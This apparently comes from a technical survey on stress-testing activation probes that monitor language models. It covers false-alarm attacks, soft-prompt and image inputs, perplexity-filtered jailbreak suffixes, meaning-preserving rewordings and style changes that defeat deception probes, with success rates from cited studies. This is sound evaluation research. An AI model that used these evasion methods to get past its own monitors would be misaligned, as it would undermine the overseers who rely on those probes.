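A false-positive attack succeeds when the probe scores an input above the threshold but the judge finds it harmless. The victims are usually other users. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated attacks that make safeguards block legitimate requests, and called for testing safeguards on false positives too. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes how an attacker can do this without users' knowledge by tampering with a prompt template they rely on. In a cascade, false alarms also send more traffic to the second model, which takes more compute to run. Where people review the alarms, they can miss real ones among many false ones.

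In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) had language models write conversations to cause either false alarms or misses in a probe that flags high-stakes situations, where a lot could go wrong or right. GPT-5 succeeded in 75.6% of its attempts to cause a false alarm and 48.9% of its attempts to cause a miss. For a probe on a smaller model, when the conversations had to fit particular scenarios such as medicine or finance, attempts to cause a miss succeeded more often (69.4%) than attempts to cause a false alarm (27.9%).

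These figures don't show which error is easier to cause in general. The researchers fixed the threshold at 0.5 in advance rather than choosing it to give a stated false positive rate on ordinary traffic, so the balance between the two errors partly reflects that choice. They also disagreed with some of the judge's labels. For example, the judge rated a user's trouble updating the mailing address on an investment account as high-stakes. A probe that didn't flag this case would be scored as wrong, even though it may have been right.

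### What to count

The same results can give very different success rates depending on whether testers count tokens, messages, conversations or attackers. Suppose the 1,000 attempts in the invented example were ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. The 40 full successes are 4% of the attempts. The attacker got help with 4% of the requests if all the successes came from four requests, and with 40% if each came from a different request.

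In general, if an event has probability $p$ at each of $n$ opportunities, the probability that it happens at least once lies between $p$ and $np$ (or 1, if $np$ is larger). If the opportunities are independent, it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

which gives about 34% for ten attempts at 4% each.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* applies this to false alarms. If a monitor has a 5% false positive rate each time it checks a harmless task, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% with five checks, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty. Neighbouring tokens in a message usually have related scores, so this chance would grow more slowly from token to token, but a low false positive rate per token can still mean frequent false alarms per message.

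An operator with a fixed budget per task has to raise the threshold as the number of checks grows, so the probe misses more attacks. In the AgentDojo data, with a 5% budget, a monitor that combined text and activations caught 2 of 14 unsafe cases when each case was one attempt, and 1 of 38 when each case was ten attempts. These counts are too small to measure the effect.

Longer conversations also give a probe more chances to catch a real attack, so the miss rate per conversation can be lower than the rate per message. A catch should count only if the probe flags the attack before the model gives the harmful help.

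The success rate per attacker depends on how many answers the attacker needs and how many attempts they make. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who needs one useful answer and makes 50 attempts succeeds 87% of the time, while one who needs five separate answers and gets one attempt at each succeeds about once in ten million times.

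## Soft prompts and other continuous inputs

Soft prompts began as a way to adapt a language model to a task with little extra storage. Retraining all the weights to sort film reviews into positive and negative, for example, means storing a full copy of the model for that one task. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, instead froze the weights and put $k$ extra vectors in front of the embeddings of the user's text.

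These vectors start as random numbers or as copies of real embeddings. The training program runs the model on labelled reviews and repeatedly shifts the vectors slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After thousands of steps, the vectors work like a written instruction.

The largest model that Lester and colleagues used, T5-XXL, has 11 billion weights and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so five extra vectors contain only 20,480 adjustable numbers. At that size, prompt tuning matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and even a single vector did well. Most smaller models needed more than one vector, but using more than 20 helped little.

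A safety tester can use the same set-up with a different goal, such as finding out whether any vectors keep a probe's score low while the model still helps with a harmful request. The answer depends on which vectors the tester allows.

### How far the vectors may stray from real tokens

Under the loosest rule, each vector can take any value. A tester who wants to stay closer to text can limit each vector's distance from a real embedding, or permit only weighted mixtures of embeddings.

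A distance limit has the form

$$\lVert v_j - e_j \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding of the original token at position $j$ and $v_j$ is the vector that replaces it. This is the closest equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixels, but $\varepsilon$ is harder to choose, because nobody can look at a slightly altered embedding and confirm that it still means "cat".

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) used a penalty instead of a limit. They minimised the task loss plus a small multiple of the squared distance from a chosen text. A vector can still end up far from the text if that lowers the task loss enough, so testers who use a penalty should report the final distances.

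Mixtures need a rule for setting the weights. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, give every vocabulary entry $i$ a number $\ell_i$ at each position and convert these numbers into weights that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i)}{\sum_k \exp(\ell_k)}$$

The vocabulary has 30,522 entries. If the original token's score is 20 and all the others are 0, the original token gets 99.994% of the weight. If its score is 10, it gets only 42%, and the rest is spread evenly over the other tokens. A mixture can therefore be almost pure text or mostly an average of the whole vocabulary.

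The distance limit and the mixture rule each allow some vectors that the other forbids. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, "lock" at (1, 0), "key" at (0, 1) and "door" at (−1, 0). The mixture rule allows any vector in the triangle between these points, and a distance limit of 0.2 allows any vector in a small disc around each point. The vector (0, 0.5) is a mixture but lies outside every disc. The vector (1.1, 0) lies in the disc around "lock" but isn't a mixture. A probe that withstands all mixtures could therefore still fail on a vector very close to a real token. An unconstrained attacker can use any vector, including ones that break both rules, such as (30, −12).

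### How much larger the space is

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a text of 20 tokens carries about 340 bits. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits a number, carry

$$20 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bits}$$

This is nearly 4,000 times as many. A text would need about 77,000 tokens, roughly a short novel, to carry as much.

These bits are an upper limit on the attacker's choices, and many of them may make no difference to the model. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many bits do make a difference. In all his detailed experiments, Fort changed the vectors immediately after the embedding table lookup, rather than activations deeper in the model, which a soft prompt can't set directly. He set no limit on the size of the change, so he could turn a vector into any other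 vector, and the results therefore carry over to soft prompts.

Fort picked random strings of tokens and searched for input vectors that made the model produce exactly those strings. The longest string he could force half the time, $t_{\max}$, grew in proportion to the number of positions $a$ whose vectors he controlled:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The constant $\kappa$ was about 24 for Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and about 128 for a version with 1.4 billion weights, so one free vector could fix more than a hundred tokens of the larger model's output. On the small model, the attack did not weaken when up to 100 other tokens separated the altered vector from the output. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still controlled about eight output tokens.

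To compare models, Fort divided the number of input bits the attacker controls by the number of output bits they determine. A vector in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits. It controls 24.2 output tokens at 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits, so the ratio is about 22 input bits per output bit. Fort's abstract gives a range of roughly 16 to 25, which fits the Pythia models, but the ratio for Microsoft's Phi-1 was 49. These results are from 2023 and cover models with at most 2.8 billion weights, far smaller than the ones that companies now monitor with probes.

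Fort also tried replacing tokens in Pythia-70M, and needed about eight replaced tokens to force one token of output. A free vector had 524 times as many bits as a token but only about 200 times as much control, so a raw count of bits overstates the advantage of vectors. Fort attributes this to training, which prepared the model for tokens and not for arbitrary vectors. The true advantage may be even smaller, because he chose the replacement tokens one at a time and a better search might have needed fewer.

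A probe at a fixed threshold outputs a single bit, alarm or no alarm. By Fort's accounting, even a 20-token text has far more bits than are needed to control that output. But the attacker also has to keep the request harmful and get a useful answer, and Fort's experiments don't measure how many bits this takes. His results are stronger evidence that vectors make an attacker's search easier than they are that no text attack exists for a given probe.

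### Why a soft prompt doesn't turn back into text

If a soft prompt defeats a probe, a tester can replace each vector with the nearest real token and check whether the resulting text also defeats it. Lester and colleagues found some evidence that it might. The tokens nearest to their trained vectors formed tight groups of related words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", while those nearest to random vectors from the same space did not. However, the nearest tokens made little sense as an instruction when read in order.

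Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues are more sceptical in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, a 2023 workshop poster. They found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and concluded that reading them as text may mislead. Both findings could be right, because Lester and colleagues compared the directions of vectors and ignored their lengths. In the three-token example, the vector (30, 0) points the same way as "lock", so "lock" is its nearest neighbour by direction, even though the two are 29 units apart.

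Khashabi and colleagues showed that a soft prompt can perform one task while its nearest tokens closely match an unrelated text, such as an instruction for a different task. They trained soft prompts for tasks like judging whether a film review is positive, and added a penalty to keep the vectors close to the unrelated text. They used 62 such texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences from the web. Across five tasks, the nearest tokens overlapped with the unrelated text by about 94% on average, and accuracy fell by less than 2% compared with unconstrained soft prompts.

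The experiments used GPT-2, an old and small model, but the effect was stronger in its larger versions. The effect was weaker for very short prompts. With only four vectors, Khashabi and colleagues struggled to match the unrelated text without losing accuracy.

A soft prompt can stay this close to unrelated text and still do its task partly because small coordinated changes to an embedding add up, as they do with pixels. If a soft prompt vector differs from a real embedding by 0.01 in each of 4,096 numbers, the distance between them is only 0.64, but a later sum that weights these numbers by 1 or −1 can change by about 41. Rounding each vector to the nearest token embedding removes these differences and their effect.

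The result of rounding is therefore weak evidence either way. If the rounded text fails to defeat the probe, quite different text may still succeed. If a soft prompt rounds to "please check my cover letter", we can't infer what happens when a user types that sentence. To find out whether text can defeat the probe, a tester has to search over text directly.

### Attackers who have the weights

Until 2023, few researchers considered attackers who can choose embeddings. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, give two reasons for this. Commercial services usually accept only natural language, and every model has its own embedding space, so vectors found on one model don't work directly on another.

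They reply that plenty of misuse needs no commercial service. Someone who wants to run fake social media accounts can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it at home. This person controls every step from the tokenizer to the output, so a threat model that restricts them to typing would leave out continuous inputs they can easily supply.

Schwinn and colleagues also set no limit on the size of the vectors. The limit on pixels keeps an altered photograph looking like the original, but a person running a model at home doesn't need to hide the vectors from anyone. In a later paper, *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), the group's more general reason is that it wants to know the model's worst-case behaviour. The 2023 paper adds that defences built for a narrow threat model tend to break once someone loosens the constraints, and it recommends keeping the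 constraints as loose as possible so that the test gives a lower bound on robustness.

The group also used soft prompts to question models whose developers had tried to delete some of their knowledge, for example about Harry Potter. They searched only for vectors that would get the model to begin an answer, and the target text did not contain the answer itself, so the vectors are less likely to have supplied the missing facts.

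The argument from open weights is harder to apply to probes, because someone running the model themselves can leave the probe out. The main reason to test probes against soft prompts is therefore to study worst-case behaviour, except in the few deployments that accept vectors from outsiders.

### Stress test or artefact

Supporters of soft prompts regard them as a stress test that takes little compute. A soft prompt can use any vector, including every real token embedding, so a probe that no soft prompt can defeat is also safe from text of the same length. Gradients make searching over vectors much faster than searching over text, which requires trying discrete replacements. Some developers also use continuous attacks in training because they are fast.

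Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, argues for using soft prompts to discover what a model can do. A person who fails to elicit a behaviour by writing prompts may just have written the wrong ones. A gradient search directly uses the model's internals, so it is less likely to miss the behaviour. A soft prompt leaked from a testing team would also be a less serious problem than a leaked text attack that works, because attackers who can only send text can't use a soft prompt.

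Nordby also turns the test into a graded measure. The conditional distance of a behaviour is the smallest number of vectors $n$ that brings the loss $L$ down to a chosen threshold $T$:

$$C = \min\{\, n : L(n) \le T \,\}$$

On Pythia-70M, at most four vectors were enough to make the model repeat a single token, lowering the loss from 19.1 to 0.0004. For a string of nine tokens, 16 vectors still left a loss of 1.16, and 64 lowered it to 0.005. Tests of probes could also measure how many free vectors an attacker needs. A probe that fails against one vector is presumably more vulnerable than one that fails only when the attacker has 50, and a pass-or-fail result would hide that difference.

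Critics reply that soft prompts expose failures that no text can cause. Findings by Bailey and colleagues and by Khashabi and colleagues support this view, because a vector far from language can move activations to places no message would. A probe's training data come from text, so its behaviour in those places is more or less accidental. A developer who redesigns a probe to fix such failures might gain nothing or make it worse on ordinary messages, as happened with many defences against small pixel changes.

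The disagreement is about whether a probe's failures on vectors predict its failures on text. If the probes that do worst against soft prompts also do worst against people writing messages, the soft-prompt test is useful even though its failure rates are too high. If the two rankings are unrelated, the test measures something defenders needn't care about. Neither Nordby nor Schwinn and colleagues tested this on probes.

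Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari come closest, with a classifier that labels financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Its final step is linear, like a probe, but its task is unrelated to safety. They generated up to 40 paraphrases of each sentence and measured how each one shifted the classifier's internal representation. They estimated that an attacker who could combine these shifts freely could change the label of about 97% of the sentences, while the actual paraphrases changed about 39%.

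Part of this gap exists because 40 paraphrases are a small sample of the possible ones, and part because the mathematical model assumes that effects grow linearly when they actually level off. The paper acknowledges both causes but doesn't fully separate them. A second version of the analysis, based on mixtures of token embeddings, predicted 76%, but the paper doesn't convert those mixtures into text.

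The continuous model overestimated how many sentences were vulnerable, but it identified which ones well. Its vulnerability measure separated sentences that a paraphrase could flip from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.91. This favours the supporters, although the measure came from the shifts of real paraphrases and not from free vectors. For now, a soft-prompt failure seems a good reason to look for a text attack on the same messages, but a poor estimate of how often one exists.

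### What a failed search shows

The supporters' argument holds only if no soft prompt can defeat the probe, but a test can only show that a particular search didn't find one that does. A soft prompt of twenty vectors with 4,096 numbers each has 81,920 numbers in total, so even a grid with two values for each number would have $2^{81{,}920}$ points. Any real search follows a few paths through this space, and each path can end at a point where every small step makes the attack worse, even though a much better attack exists elsewhere.

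Prompt tuning often fails even when nobody is defending the model. Lester and colleagues tried it on five sizes of T5 whose original training had left them with an awkward output format, and only two worked well. On many tasks the mid-sized models never learned to produce a valid label and scored zero, while the smallest model did better than larger ones. Repeated runs gave similar results, so a tester who saw the same failure three times would have had no sign that another set-up could succeed.

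Nordby added soft prompts to Pythia models to test whether the models would then predict ordinary text better. A single soft-prompt vector made the predictions slightly worse than no vector. He suspects the cause was noisy or incomplete training on limited computing power, and he warns that results depend on the settings and starting point of the search for a soft prompt.

When nearly all of a mixture's weight is on one token, small changes to the underlying numbers $\ell_i$ barely affect the mixture. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari ran into this problem and had to start one of their experiments from a less concentrated mixture. A search that starts close to pure text can therefore appear stuck even if the probe is easy to defeat.

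They also calculate what a tester may conclude from a run of failures. If a search fails on all $n$ independently drawn messages, then with confidence $1-\delta$ its true success rate is at most

$$1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

For 100 messages and 95% confidence, this is about 3%. But the 3% applies only to that search procedure, with its settings and budget. A different procedure could succeed on every message. A successful attack is valid evidence however it was found, because anyone can run the input again and check it.

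A failed search for an attack is more informative if the tester has shown that the same search succeeds where it should, for instance on a probe with a known flaw. Even then, the failure may reflect the limits of the search as well as the robustness of the probe.

### Images as continuous inputs

Most users can't send vectors to a model, but many can send pictures. In one common design described by Fort, an encoder turns the picture into vectors and the model inserts them among the text embeddings. These vectors don't have to match any token. Later positions mix in information from them, so a picture can change the activations a probe reads even where the text stays the same.

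Pixel values are whole numbers, so a picture is not strictly continuous, but the steps are small enough for gradient methods to work. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits. An ordinary user with one small picture therefore controls nearly as many bits as a tester with 20 free vectors. Even if the attacker starts from a given photograph and may change each value by at most 8, the 17 options per value still provide about 615,000 bits.

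The user has less freedom than these figures suggest, because the encoder can produce only some vectors. Pictures therefore give the attacker more freedom than text but less than unrestricted soft prompts of the same length. Pictures are also easier to judge than soft prompts. If the written request is unchanged and the photograph looks the same as before, a person can confirm that the message still asks for something harmful.

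According to Schwinn and colleagues, Carlini and others found in 2023 that attacks through images worked on models that accept both pictures and text, while the text attacks of the time mostly failed. Carlini's group suspected that the text attacks failed because their search methods were too weak, and later that year Zou and colleagues published a stronger method that succeeded.

Schwinn and colleagues list audio alongside images as an input that brings in the weaknesses of continuous spaces. Fort adds retrieval systems that insert documents as vectors instead of text, which lets whoever controls the retrieval choose the vectors. A text-only test, however thorough, covers none of these routes. A test with images also has to process each upload as the live service does, since resizing or compressing an image may erase the small changes that an attack depends on.

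## Adversarial text and the limits placed on it

A tester who restricts the attacker to text must also decide what text to allow. A probe can pass a test in which the attacker may only add 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, but fail one in which the attacker may send any message.

### What the attacker may write

Most tests allow one of the following:

| Permitted text | What stays fixed | What the attacker chooses |
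|---|---|---|
| Added suffix | The harmful request | A set number of tokens after it |
| Fixed template | A list of wrappers, such as role-playing scenarios | Which wrapper to put around the request |
| Paraphrase | The meaning of the request | The wording |
| New message on a set subject | The subject and the harmful purpose | Everything else |
| Conversation | The goal and the number of turns | Each user message, after reading the model's last reply |

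With 30 fixed templates, $S(x)$ has 30 members, so a tester can try them all and report the exact worst-case score. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{90}$ possible values, so the tester has to search. Paraphrases and new messages have no simple count, and someone must also judge whether each one still makes the harmful request. A suffix needs less judging because the request stays in the message word for word, although a suffix such as "ignore that and write a poem" can cancel it.

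Length limits are easy to enforce but need a justification. A test restricted to short messages would have missed the poor performance of Google DeepMind's averaging probe on very long prompts.

The position of the added text also matters, because each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. Text before a request can therefore change the activations at the request's tokens, while text after it can't. If a probe takes the highest score of any token, no suffix can push that score below what the request scores alone. The same suffix may lower the score much more if the probe averages over the message or reads only the last token. Results for suffixes can depend heavily on how the probe combines its scores, and they don't carry over to text placed before the request.

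In a conversation, the model's replies enter the context along with the attacker's messages and affect later activations, so replaying messages written for a different model is a weaker test than letting the attacker respond to the target model's replies. The attacker can also spread a request over several messages without stating it outright in any of them, so the tester has to state whether the probe scores each message separately or the whole conversation.

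A chat service surrounds the user's message with control tokens and a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Anyone who can edit these could remove the safety instructions or write the first words of the model's answer, a technique known as prefilling. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) rules out all of this. Its attacker sends one message and gets one reply, and every model runs with the safety-focused system prompt of Meta's Llama 2. Gemma-7b often started to comply and then refused, but only when this prompt was present.

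### A limit built from pairs of tokens

Boreiko and colleagues proposed a single limit for comparing jailbreaks as different as gibberish and persuasive appeals in good English. The limit excludes text much stranger than what people write.

Strangeness here means perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 100 means that each token was, on average, as hard to guess as one of 100 equally likely options. Researchers usually compute it with a neural network. Boreiko and colleagues instead use an N-gram model, which is a table of how often short token sequences occur. Theirs uses pairs ($N = 2$), and estimates the probability of a token from the one before it:

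$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

The counts $C$ come from one trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and Reddit posts. If "login" occurred 2 million times and "page" followed it 20,000 times, the probability of "page" after "login" would be 1 in 100. The model adds one to the count of every pair, so a pair that never occurs gets a tiny probability instead of zero.

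For a window of $W$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}_N = \left( \prod_{n=N}^{W} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-N+1}, \ldots, w_{n-1})} \right)^{\frac{1}{W-N+1}}$$

Under the threat model, an eight-token window slides along the message, and its perplexity must stay below 38,276. Each window contains seven pairs of adjacent tokens, so the exponent in the perplexity formula is 1/7.

That is a generous limit. If all seven pairs have a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. Replacing one of them with a one-in-a-million pair raises it only to

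$$\left(100^6 \times 10^6\right)^{1/7} = 10^{18/7} \approx 373$$

With four such pairs it is about 19,300, which still passes, and with five it is about 72,000, which doesn't. A window can therefore pass even when more than half its pairs are extremely rare.

The team chose 38,276 because 99.9% of ten million windows of real text fall below it. They used token pairs and eight-token windows because that combination best separated real text from 95 known gibberish suffixes. Sequences of three or more tokens did worse because many of them are rare even in ordinary writing.

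The 99.9% figure also held for about 27,600 instructions from a public dataset, but these averaged only 30 tokens. A message of 1,000 tokens contains 125 non-overlapping windows. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, about 12% of such messages would have at least one failing window, even before counting overlapping windows.

The figure doesn't hold across languages either. The filter rejected 0.3% of the team's harmful requests in English, but 29% in German translation and 69% in Finnish. A threat model that used this filter as its limit would exclude most of the Finnish requests, even though they are ordinary text that a Finnish-speaking attacker could write.

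### How the attacks did under the limit

Boreiko and colleagues ran five known attacks on ten open models with 1 to 13 billion weights, using 300 harmful requests. They ran each attack without the filter, then with it, and finally adapted the attack to search only texts that pass the filter. The attacker could use the models' weights, though only the gradient-guided attack needed them. The table gives the average success rates.

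| Attack | Text it varies | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | A suffix inside a fixed template | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| Gradient-guided search (GCG) | A suffix | 28% | About 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Text in front of the request | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | The wording of the request | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | A suffix of likely words | 10% | 9% | 10% |

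The paper prints 9% for the original gradient-guided attack under the filter, but the ten models' results average about 1%.

The filter completely stopped the strongest original attack but lowered the adapted version's average success by only seven percentage points, so testing only the original attacks would have overstated its protection. The adapted attack's success fell from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B.

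Boreiko and colleagues conclude that success rates against modern safety-trained models are lower than earlier work suggested. That conclusion seems odd when one attack still succeeds 82% of the time. Their finding that searched suffixes beat attacks designed to be fluent is better supported. AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST, which all try to produce readable text, each averaged at most 19% under the limit.

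The adapted suffixes still aren't readable. For random search on Llama 2 7B, the median pair-based perplexity fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit. Median perplexity computed with Llama 2 fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, still well above 5,000, the threshold at which a filter using that measure would pass 99.9% of real text. The limit excludes rare pairs but still allows a lot of nonsense, and the example in the paper consists largely of common words that make no sense together.

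A tighter limit reduces attack success further. In a smaller test with 50 requests, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B when the threshold passed only 95% of real text. But a live service with that threshold would reject far more text from ordinary users.

Some of the adapted attacks may not be possible to type, because a shortcut in the random search may have produced token sequences that change when converted to text and back. The paper acknowledges the shortcut but doesn't report how many attacks it affected. None of the models had a probe, so the success rates apply only to the models' own refusals. Researchers who test probes can reuse the permitted set, but they would need to measure success rates against probes themselves.

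### Counting computation

Two attacks with the same success rate can differ enormously in what they cost to run. Running time depends on the hardware, and a count of messages sent leaves out any helper models that the attacker runs. Boreiko and colleagues therefore count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps that all the models perform during the search. A model with $d$ weights that processes $k$ tokens uses about

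$$2 \times k \times d$$

operations, and computing gradients takes about twice as many again. Under the filter, the median random search against Llama 2 7B took $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, which is equivalent to passing about 3.8 million tokens through the model. A processor that sustained $10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in about nine minutes. Without the filter, the search took about two-thirds as much computation.

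This measure leaves out work done before the attack starts. As the paper notes, looking up a finished jailbreak in an online list would count as zero FLOPs. The random search and AutoDAN both start from text that people prepared earlier, so they take more work than their FLOP counts show. The paper argues, however, that such attacks are short-lived because developers tend to patch known templates. This is plausible for a popular jailbreak, but it depends on the developer finding out about it.

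They also give several reasons for preferring a table of pair counts to a neural measure of fluency. A limit based on the attacked model's perplexity changes from one model to the next. Adversarial text can also fool a neural network, and running one on every candidate takes a lot of compute. A table is quick to consult and shows which pairs made a text look strange and where they usually occur. For example, the adapted gradient-guided suffixes against Llama 2 7B contained unusually many pairs found on Reddit.

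In a comparison on 50 requests, random search succeeded 62% of the time whether the filter used pair counts or Llama 2's own perplexity, but the attack took about 4.5 times as much computation with the Llama 2 filter. Boreiko and colleagues argue that a filter that needs a lot of computation gives a false sense of security, because researchers run out of computing power and mistake the attack's failure for robustness. The extra computation won't deter many attackers either, since it lengthens the attack from nine minutes to about 40, though an operator might answer that making attacks harder is the whole point of a defence.

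### Whether fluent text is realistic

People often use a fluency limit to make a test realistic, and it does so for ordinary users, who rarely type strings of symbols. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that lead models to state falsehoods, and objects that gibberish gives little insight into how such errors arise in real use. This is a good objection if the worry is that an innocent question will produce a wrong answer.

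Requiring adversarial text to look natural makes much less sense when the attacker is trying to get past a probe, since usually no human reads the message before the model does. Someone who finds a working suffix online can paste it without understanding it. As Gilmer and colleagues argued about images, a limit on appearance makes sense only if the attacker has some reason to respect it.

Fluent attacks can also be harder to find. Under the limit set by Boreiko and colleagues, attacks designed for readability succeeded far less often than nonsensical suffixes. A tester who permits only fluent text may therefore set the attacker a harder problem than the real one, making the probe look more robust than it is. But people can write fluent jailbreaks by hand and share them, and an automatic rewriter's low success rate is weak evidence of what those people can do.

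Plenty of harmless text isn't fluent. A language model can assign low probability to error logs, pasted tables, source code and messages full of typos. A deployed probe has to handle such text, and an attacker can imitate it.

A better reason for a fluency limit is that the service has a fluency filter. Messages above the filter's threshold then never get an answer, so leaving them out of $S$ describes the system correctly. The tester should apply the filter with its actual threshold and report how many harmless messages it blocks. If there is no filter, the limit excludes attacks that would have worked. Boreiko and colleagues assume there is a filter, but they have no data on what real attackers send, so their experiments can't show how common gibberish is in practice.

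### Keeping the meaning as well

Neither fluency nor a high similarity score guarantees that a rewritten prompt still means the same thing. Liang and colleagues point out that asking for $p$ in $24 = 2p$ is nearly identical to asking for $p$ in $24 = 3p$, but the answers differ. They permit only prompts that are coherent and equivalent in meaning to the original, such as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" for the first equation.

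A language model checks whether the two prompts are equivalent. They must imply each other, and the new prompt must add no information, leave out nothing essential, preserve the meaning and have the same correct answer. These conditions rule out changing the 2 to a 3. They also rule out putting "Respond falsely:" in front of the question, because a model that then gives a wrong answer is only following instructions.

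To keep the text coherent, Liang and colleagues have another language model write all the candidates and assume that its output reads naturally. They then check the results with the perplexity of GPT-2, an older neural model, and count anything above 60 as an error. This limit is far stricter in practice than 38,276, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because GPT-2 uses all the preceding words and the score covers the whole prompt.

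One study tested a rewording attack on 347 exam questions and counted a success if any of 30 tries produced a wrong answer with a false explanation. On Llama-3-3B, the attack succeeded on 80% of the questions, but repeating the original question 30 times gave 48%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, rewording raised the rate from 10% to 37%. Without the unaltered baseline, a reader would credit the attack with many errors that the model makes anyway. Tests of probes need the same baseline, since some harmful messages score below the threshold before anyone changes them.

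The paper reports almost no change in meaning, but that measurement came from the same checker that approved the prompts. In a separate comparison, two human annotators agreed with only 77% and 68% of the checker's verdicts that two prompts were equivalent. Some of the successful attacks may therefore have changed the question slightly.

*REALISTA* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, keeps the same two requirements but uses a different search method. It starts with several valid rewordings of a question, blends the model's internal representations of them, has a language model turn the blend back into text, and checks the text for equivalence. On Llama-3-3B, this succeeded on 97% of the questions, compared with 80% for the earlier method. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the two methods were about equal, at 27 to 28%.

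Both methods work under the same requirements, so the higher figure for Llama-3-3B shows that the earlier search missed many successful rewordings. The new method also worked on models that reason before answering, raising the rate for GPT-5-Mini from 2% to 21%. Two human raters each found that about 5% of its prompts had changed in meaning, though the sample was small.

The same experiments included LARGO, an earlier method without the meaning requirement. It searches freely among internal vectors and then has the model put the result into words. Its prompts for Llama-3-3B differed in meaning from the original 97% of the time. Readable text produced from a successful vector therefore may not make the same request.

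Another 2026 paper, *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, keeps the equivalence and coherence checks, but in one version the attacker cannot see the model's output probabilities. Because the limits on text can stay the same while the attacker's access changes, it is easier to see the effect of each.

None of these papers tests a probe, and full equivalence is probably too strict for a misuse probe. The rule against adding information would exclude a false claim to be a security auditor, or a story wrapped around the request. An attacker only needs an equally useful answer, even if the new message differs in meaning from the original. Full equivalence still suits a controlled comparison, because every permitted message keeps the original label, much as a slightly altered photograph does, but it covers far fewer messages than a real attacker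 can send.

### Changes of style without an attacker

A probe can also fail when people phrase things differently for innocent reasons. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained linear probes on four of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts, one asking for honest answers and the other for deliberately false ones. The probes told the two sets of responses apart almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.998.

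Kumar then added a one-sentence request for a particular style to both system prompts. The eight styles included a pirate, Shakespeare, a five-year-old and a flat robotic voice. The average AUROC across the styles fell to 0.65 on the smallest model, 0.76 and 0.61 on the next two, and 0.49 on the largest, which is no better than chance.

The paper lists this test under adversarial robustness, but nobody searched for an input that would defeat the probe. The test used the same eight styles for every question and averaged the results over them. An attacker would pick whichever style worked for a given message. Suppose a probe missed 10% of harmful messages in each of eight styles, and the misses were independent. A test of ordinary variation would give a 10% miss rate, but such an attacker could get $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%, of the messages past the probe.

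Poor results on ordinary variation are therefore evidence of poor robustness to attack, provided the attacker can make the same changes. Good results are much weaker evidence of robustness. In Kumar's experiment, the style instruction was in the system prompt, which the attacker in the N-gram threat model can't change. A user could ask for a pirate's voice in an ordinary message, but the experiment didn't test whether that has the same effect.

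Kumar also trained probes on plain responses plus four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The AUROC on those four was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that the earlier collapse on the largest model was entirely due to narrow training data.

The results don't support so strong a conclusion. In the second experiment on the largest model, the probes read layer 34 instead of layer 27, and a probe trained only on plain responses already scored 0.921 on the unfamiliar styles. Varied training data added 0.062. The paper attributes the difference between the two plain probes to the change of layer, which would account for most of the recovery from 0.49.

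It is also unclear what these probes detect. In 29 to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. On the two models where Kumar checked, the probe separated these responses from honest ones as well as it separated successful lies. Kumar thinks the evidence favours the simpler explanation that the probe recognises the deceptive system prompt, though it could instead be detecting an intention to deceive. A probe that recognises the prompt might miss a model that lies without being told to, even if the probe was trained on many styles.

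## What the attacker can see and how often they can try

Two attackers who are allowed to send the same messages can have very different chances against a probe. One might see the probe's score after every attempt and keep trying all night, while the other might see only that they got no answer and lose their account an hour later.

### Kinds of access

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are ambiguous for a probe because an attacker may or may not see the model's weights, the probe's weights, and each of several outputs.

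| What the attacker has | What the attacker can compute or infer |
|---|---|
| Knowledge that a probe exists | Roughly which subjects may raise an alarm, but nothing about a particular message |
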